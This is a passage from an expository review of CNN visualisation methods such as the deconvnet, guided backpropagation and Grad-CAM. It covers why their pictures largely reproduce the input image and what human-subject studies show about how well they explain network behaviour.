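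Rectification alone, however, cannot produce a picture of the trilobite, which also requires some record of where the network responded. Two of the eight versions use no forward record, so any edges in their pictures must come from the weights. In the theory for random networks, recovery similarly requires positive backward weights and a way to select the filters that responded.

### How much the forward record contains

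Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information about the photograph is preserved in the switches and ReLU masks recorded during the forward pass. They trained separate networks to reconstruct a photograph from a convolutional network's output, with the switches, the masks or both as additional input. They compared the reconstruction errors on validation images, using a measure based on squared pixel differences.

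| Forward record supplied | Error, with masks alone set to 100 |
|---|---|
| ReLU masks | 100 |
| Switches | 64 |
| Switches and masks | 54 |

With both masks and switches, the error was 46% lower than with masks alone and 15% lower than with switches alone. The switches therefore preserve more of the photograph than the masks do, although they contribute less to the sharpness of the reversed networks' pictures.

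These results are compatible. An inverse network learns to extract whatever information the record contains, including the exact position of each maximum, while a reversed network can only use the record in one fixed way. Squared pixel error also depends heavily on whether colours are correct over large areas, whereas viewers judge sharpness mainly by edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi do not report the error of an inverse network that uses no record of the forward pass. Their comparison therefore ranks the switches and masks but does not show how much either adds to the output activations.

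### The comparison with Fourier phase

Switches and masks preserve a recognisable picture even though they record where a network responded but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain this by comparing the switches and masks with the phases of a Fourier transform.

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. If we randomise the amplitudes and keep the phases, the edges of the original image remain visible, because the crests of many waves still line up there.

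In a reversed network, the switches correspond to the positions of the crests. Rectification preserves the sign of a signal, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call its polarity. Reversing a wave's sign shifts its phase by half a cycle, turning crests into troughs. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a backward signal that is also never negative has the right polarity.

To illustrate this, they sent random positive values backwards through the deconvnet and the hybrid and showed the results beside an image that kept its phases but not its amplitudes. The pictures looked alike, with the outlines intact and the shading wrong.

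This is only an analogy, supported by one set of pictures, but the later theory gives it some mathematical content. In the random network, guided backpropagation loses each patch's length, which is its overall strength, like an amplitude. It keeps the patch's direction, which is the pattern of light and dark that a viewer uses to recognise shapes.

### What changes when the weights are trained

The theorems do not apply directly to trained networks, whose weights are not independent Gaussian numbers. For these networks, Nie and colleagues give a less formal argument in two parts.

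Trained filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches. A patch that points away from all of them activates none, and guided backpropagation cannot restore it. Nie and colleagues call the region of such patches a dead zone. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to disappear, and later layers remove more patches. The projection is therefore a partial copy of the photograph. This fits the difference between the two versions of VGG-16, since the one with random weights reproduced every detail and the trained one left out much of the background.

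Second, Nie and colleagues argue that the surviving picture is the same for every class. They chose two units at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, numbers 26 and 44, and plotted histograms of the weights leading into each. Both histograms were narrow and close to Gaussian, and looked almost identical. They infer that projecting any unit in this layer gives nearly the same picture, which they write as F(x). A class score's picture is a weighted sum of these unit pictures with non-negative weights, so it is also F(x) after rescaling.

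The histograms do not justify this inference, because a histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which inputs they belong to. The weights (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) have the same histogram, yet rectification keeps the first input in one case and the second in the other. The inference holds only if the layers below also turn different selections of inputs into nearly the same picture.

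The assumption seems to be roughly correct for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The class-change experiments produced very similar pictures, and replacing the trained fully connected layers with random ones hardly affected guided backpropagation. For trained networks, though, the formula F(x) is more a summary of these measurements than an explanation of them.

Nie and colleagues also considered whether guided backpropagation is only an edge detector. For three photographs, they compared its pictures with those from a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its left. The pictures looked similar at first glance, but the simple detector marked every horizontal change in brightness, including those in the background. Guided backpropagation left out some of the background because of the network's trained weights.

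### A different route to the loss of class information

Sixt and colleagues proved a related result for other backward rules, including the version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. Each step of these rules multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same picture.

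Suppose, for example, that each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its signal to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If the signals for two classes start as far apart as possible, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), they become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) after one layer. After five layers they are almost identical, at (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). Negative fractions could keep the signals apart, but these rules have none.

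The theorem does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Both methods multiply by the original weights, some of which are negative, and then rectify the result, so their backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different kind of failure and say their results agree with the analysis by Nie and colleagues. They measured the convergence for these two methods but did not prove it.

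They also reject an earlier suggestion that missing ReLU masks and pooling switches cause the insensitivity to class. Guided backpropagation is good evidence for their view, because it uses both and still gives nearly the same picture for different classes. The information recorded in the forward pass explains why the picture resembles the photograph, but adding more of it does not make the picture specific to a class.

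Recent theoretical work has not closed this gap. *Playing the Network Backward* proves its main results for gradients and a family of LRP rules, not for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical classification of explanation methods, lists guided backpropagation's insensitivity to a network's weights as an empirical finding, explicitly not a theorem.

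### Whether the pictures are unrelated to decisions

Nie and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation partially recover the image, and that this recovery is "unrelated to the network decisions". This follows from the mathematics for the random three-layer network, but the claim is too strong for trained networks, as their own experiments show.

The trained convolutional layers influence which patches of the image remain visible in the projection, and the class scores depend on the image only through these layers. If a patch activates no filter in the first layer, a slight change to it will usually leave all the scores unchanged. A plain wall may be missing from the projection because the network has no feature for it, which is relevant to how the network classifies rooms. The projection cannot show which of the visible patches counted for "bedroom",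 which counted against it and which made no difference.

The projections contain little information about why the network chose one class over another. They contain some information about what its filters respond to, mixed with a large amount from the input photograph. A control network with random weights would help to separate the two, because details that appear in its projections but not in the trained network's reflect the learned filters.

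The theory also applies less well to units in early layers. It relies on averages over many filters whose weights have no particular pattern. A trained unit in layer two may depend mainly on a few first-layer filters, and its projection is then a combination of those filters, not a copy of the patch. Image recovery therefore explains pictures that start from class scores much better than it explains the corners and edges that Zeiler and Fergus found in layer two.

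## Tests with people who read the images

A viewer can easily recognise a dog in a projection that largely reproduces the photograph without learning what the network responded to. Researchers can test whether viewers have learned this by showing them an image and asking a question whose answer depends on the network. A 2016 study did this with deconvnet projections that started from class scores. Later studies used other kinds of image, so how far their results apply to projections depends on the task.

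### Naming the class behind a picture

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tested whether people can tell which class a visualisation represents. They took PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs that contained exactly two kinds of labelled object and made visualisations for each kind using AlexNet and VGG-16. They then asked 43 paid workers which of the two objects each visualisation depicted. Four methods applied to 90 combinations of photograph and class produced 360 visualisations, and each received nine answers.

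Two of the methods were the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The other two multiplied these pictures by a map from Grad-CAM, the method that the paper introduced. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aₖ of the last convolutional layer a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

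map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

In VGG-16, the result has only 14 by 14 values, so it shows only roughly where the evidence for a class lies. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the photograph and multiplied it by the projection, pixel by pixel.

The coarse map adds class information because its weights come from the true gradient, which keeps the negative values that the other two methods remove. Suppose a pixel on a dog's ear has the value 0.8 in the projections for both "dog" and "cat". If the coarse map is 0.9 there for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", multiplying the two maps gives 0.72 and 0.08, so the ear nearly disappears from the "cat" picture.

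| Picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

The paper gives the same figure for both combinations but calls the one with guided backpropagation the best of the four, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

Each photograph had two pictures, one for each of its classes. If a method ignores the class, the two pictures look the same, and a worker who gives the same answer to both is right once and wrong once. Such a method should therefore score about 50%, however clear its pictures are. The deconvnet scored close to that, at 53.33%, as expected from the earlier class-change experiments.

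Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the deconvnet distinguishes classes better than guided backpropagation, although its pictures are less pleasing. Nie and colleagues' measurements of the distances between pictures for two classes give slight support to the same conclusion. The gap of nine points is less certain than it would be with 810 independent answers per method, because nine people looking at the same picture tend to agree. The standard error of each percentage would be about 1.8 points if all the answers were independent. If the nine people always agreed, it would be about 5.3 points, and neither method would differ clearly from guessing.

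An answer also counts as correct if it matches the class the researchers started from, whether or not the network depended on the marked pixels. A hand-drawn outline of the right object would have scored close to 100%. Selvaraju and colleagues separately compared the pictures with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.261 for the two multiplied together. Nearly all of the improvement over guided backpropagation therefore came from Grad-CAM's coarse map, and the fine detail from the projection made little difference to this measure.

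Multiplication works best when the evidence for two classes lies in different places, as with a cat and a dog, because it cannot separate classes that depend on the same pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues point to the stripes in a picture for "tiger cat" as a detail that matters for that label, but the same stripes would presumably appear for any class whose coarse map covers the animal. This problem is worse for scene labels, since "bedroom" and "hotel room" may both depend on the bed.

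### Predicting what activates a hidden unit

The deconvnet was originally meant to describe hidden units, which needs a different test. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict how a feature map would respond to new photographs. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

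The reference images were either natural photographs or synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels until the map's activation peaked. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with synthetic ones. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones. Participants were also faster and more confident with natural images, and experts did no better than beginners.

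Borowski and colleagues did not test deconvolutional projections. Unlike their synthetic images, a projection starts from a real photograph and keeps much of its structure, so it might have done better or worse. Their result still matters for the nine-image display of Zeiler and Fergus, which shows each projection beside a natural patch. A reader who correctly describes a feature map from this display may have learned everything from the patches. To show that the projections help, researchers would have to compare the full display with the patches alone, using a harder task than Borowski and colleagues did, because 92% accuracy leaves little room for improvement.

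A harder task followed a year later. Zeiler and Fergus's main argument for projections was that they separate the part of a patch that excites the map from the rest. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could make this separation. They covered a strongly activating photograph with a square in two different positions and asked which of the two copies would activate the unit more. Each of five groups had 50 participants and saw a different kind of reference image:

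- synthetic images
- natural photographs
- five natural photographs and four synthetic images
- natural photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no reference images

The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, and the other four groups were right 66% to 67% of the time. Simple rules did almost as well. For example, someone who knew nothing about the unit would have been right about 63% of the time by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible.

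Two of these conditions resemble Zeiler and Fergus's display. The mixed set paired natural photographs with another kind of picture, and the blurred photographs marked the important part directly. Neither helped more than plain photographs. This makes it less likely that adding projections to patches would help much, but it still might, because a projection can show finer structure than a single sharp patch. The squares were also large, so a participant could not benefit from knowing exactly which lines within a patch mattered.

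The advantage of natural images in the original task is not limited to GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. About 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. People were right about 80% of the time with natural images, and did worse with synthetic ones for every network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which replaced the human participants with a computer model of their judgements, used only natural images because the pattern was by then so consistent.

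The 80% accuracy depended on choosing extreme examples. In two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers did not think the task had become unfair, because the activations formed a smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. The nine-image display also shows only extreme examples, so its readers might overestimate how well they can predict a unit's response.

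### Correct answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people can score above chance in the two-choice task without understanding the unit. The study replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about what excites the unit. Guessing would have given 50% correct answers, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled them.

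Elimination could also have favoured natural images over synthetic ones, because a natural image that only weakly activates a unit may be easier to compare with a new photograph. However, Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. People still did better with natural images, at 73% correct against about 65% with synthetic ones, so elimination cannot explain the whole difference.

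To avoid this shortcut, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature would respond, or to describe the feature in their own words. They used features from six vision transformers, extracted with sparse autoencoders, and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine natural images and nine heatmaps together, so the results do not show which kind of picture helped. But the clicking task would suit projections, since a projection is supposed to show where a unit responded and what it responded to.

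None of these prediction studies showed people a projection of a hidden unit. The workers who named the units of a scene network for Zhou and colleagues saw only cropped photographs, not projections. A direct test could give one group the image patches alone, a second group the patches with their projections, and a third group the patches with projections from another active unit at the same position. If the last two groups did equally well, any benefit from the projections would come from the outlines of the photographs rather than from the unit.

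### Clear pictures and confident viewers

A sharp outline of a dog would look much the same for another class, but viewers can't tell this from the picture, so it seems to explain the label "dog". A noisy gradient map, by contrast, looks hard to interpret. The sharper picture may therefore make people more willing to give an answer without giving them more information about the network.

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, measured something similar for guided backpropagation, gradient maps and LRP, but not for the deconvnet. They used each method to rank the pixels in ten photographs of happy or angry faces, then showed 62 people only the top 5% to 60%. The participants could answer "happiness", "anger" or "I don't know".

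When 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, people named an emotion almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with the gradient map, and they also named the correct emotion more often. But the classifier behind the pictures was right for only 59% of the 114 faces in the collection, less than the 61% it would have scored by always answering "happiness". Pictures that helped people see the true emotion were therefore probably showing them the face rather than what the classifier relied on.

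On faces that the classifier got wrong, people also gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful tendency to follow the model. A simpler explanation is that, with only two emotions to choose from, every wrong answer matches the classifier's, so people who say "I don't know" less often will match it more often. Under either explanation, clearer pictures increased the number of wrong answers as well as right ones.

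*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, some of them misleading. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed roughly whether they relied on the object or the caption. Fifty workers then tried to judge this from two kinds of saliency map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They said they were very confident in a similar share of their right and wrong answers, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the network.

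Colin and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and score when they compared networks. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but these features had the lowest score in the clicking task, 71 on a scale where chance is 50. Participants were slightly less confident about the features of a transformer of similar size trained with labels, averaging 3.61, but those features scored 86.

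Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who predicted a network's answers were about equally confident with and without saliency maps. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network had correctly recognised the object, but for only 36.7% of those in which it had missed the object, where an explanation would be most useful. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) lists conflicting results for systems that answer questions about images. In one study, maps helped people to predict the system's accuracy only when it was wrong. In another, they did not help and sometimes made predictions worse.

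Visualisations can also affect how much people trust a network. In a second experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers pairs of visualisations, one from AlexNet and one from VGG-16, for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM.

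The researchers take this as evidence that the pictures help people trust the right network. But the workers may simply have preferred the network with the cleaner pictures. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation also gives a detailed picture from a VGG-16 with random weights, so the workers might have preferred an untrained VGG-16 to a trained AlexNet. Including that comparison would have shown whether they were judging the network or the picture.

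Selvaraju and colleagues also give an example in which visualisations suggested a claim they could check. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. When they examined the training photographs, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps gave them a reason to examine the photographs, although counting the men and women in the training set would have revealed the same imbalance without the maps.
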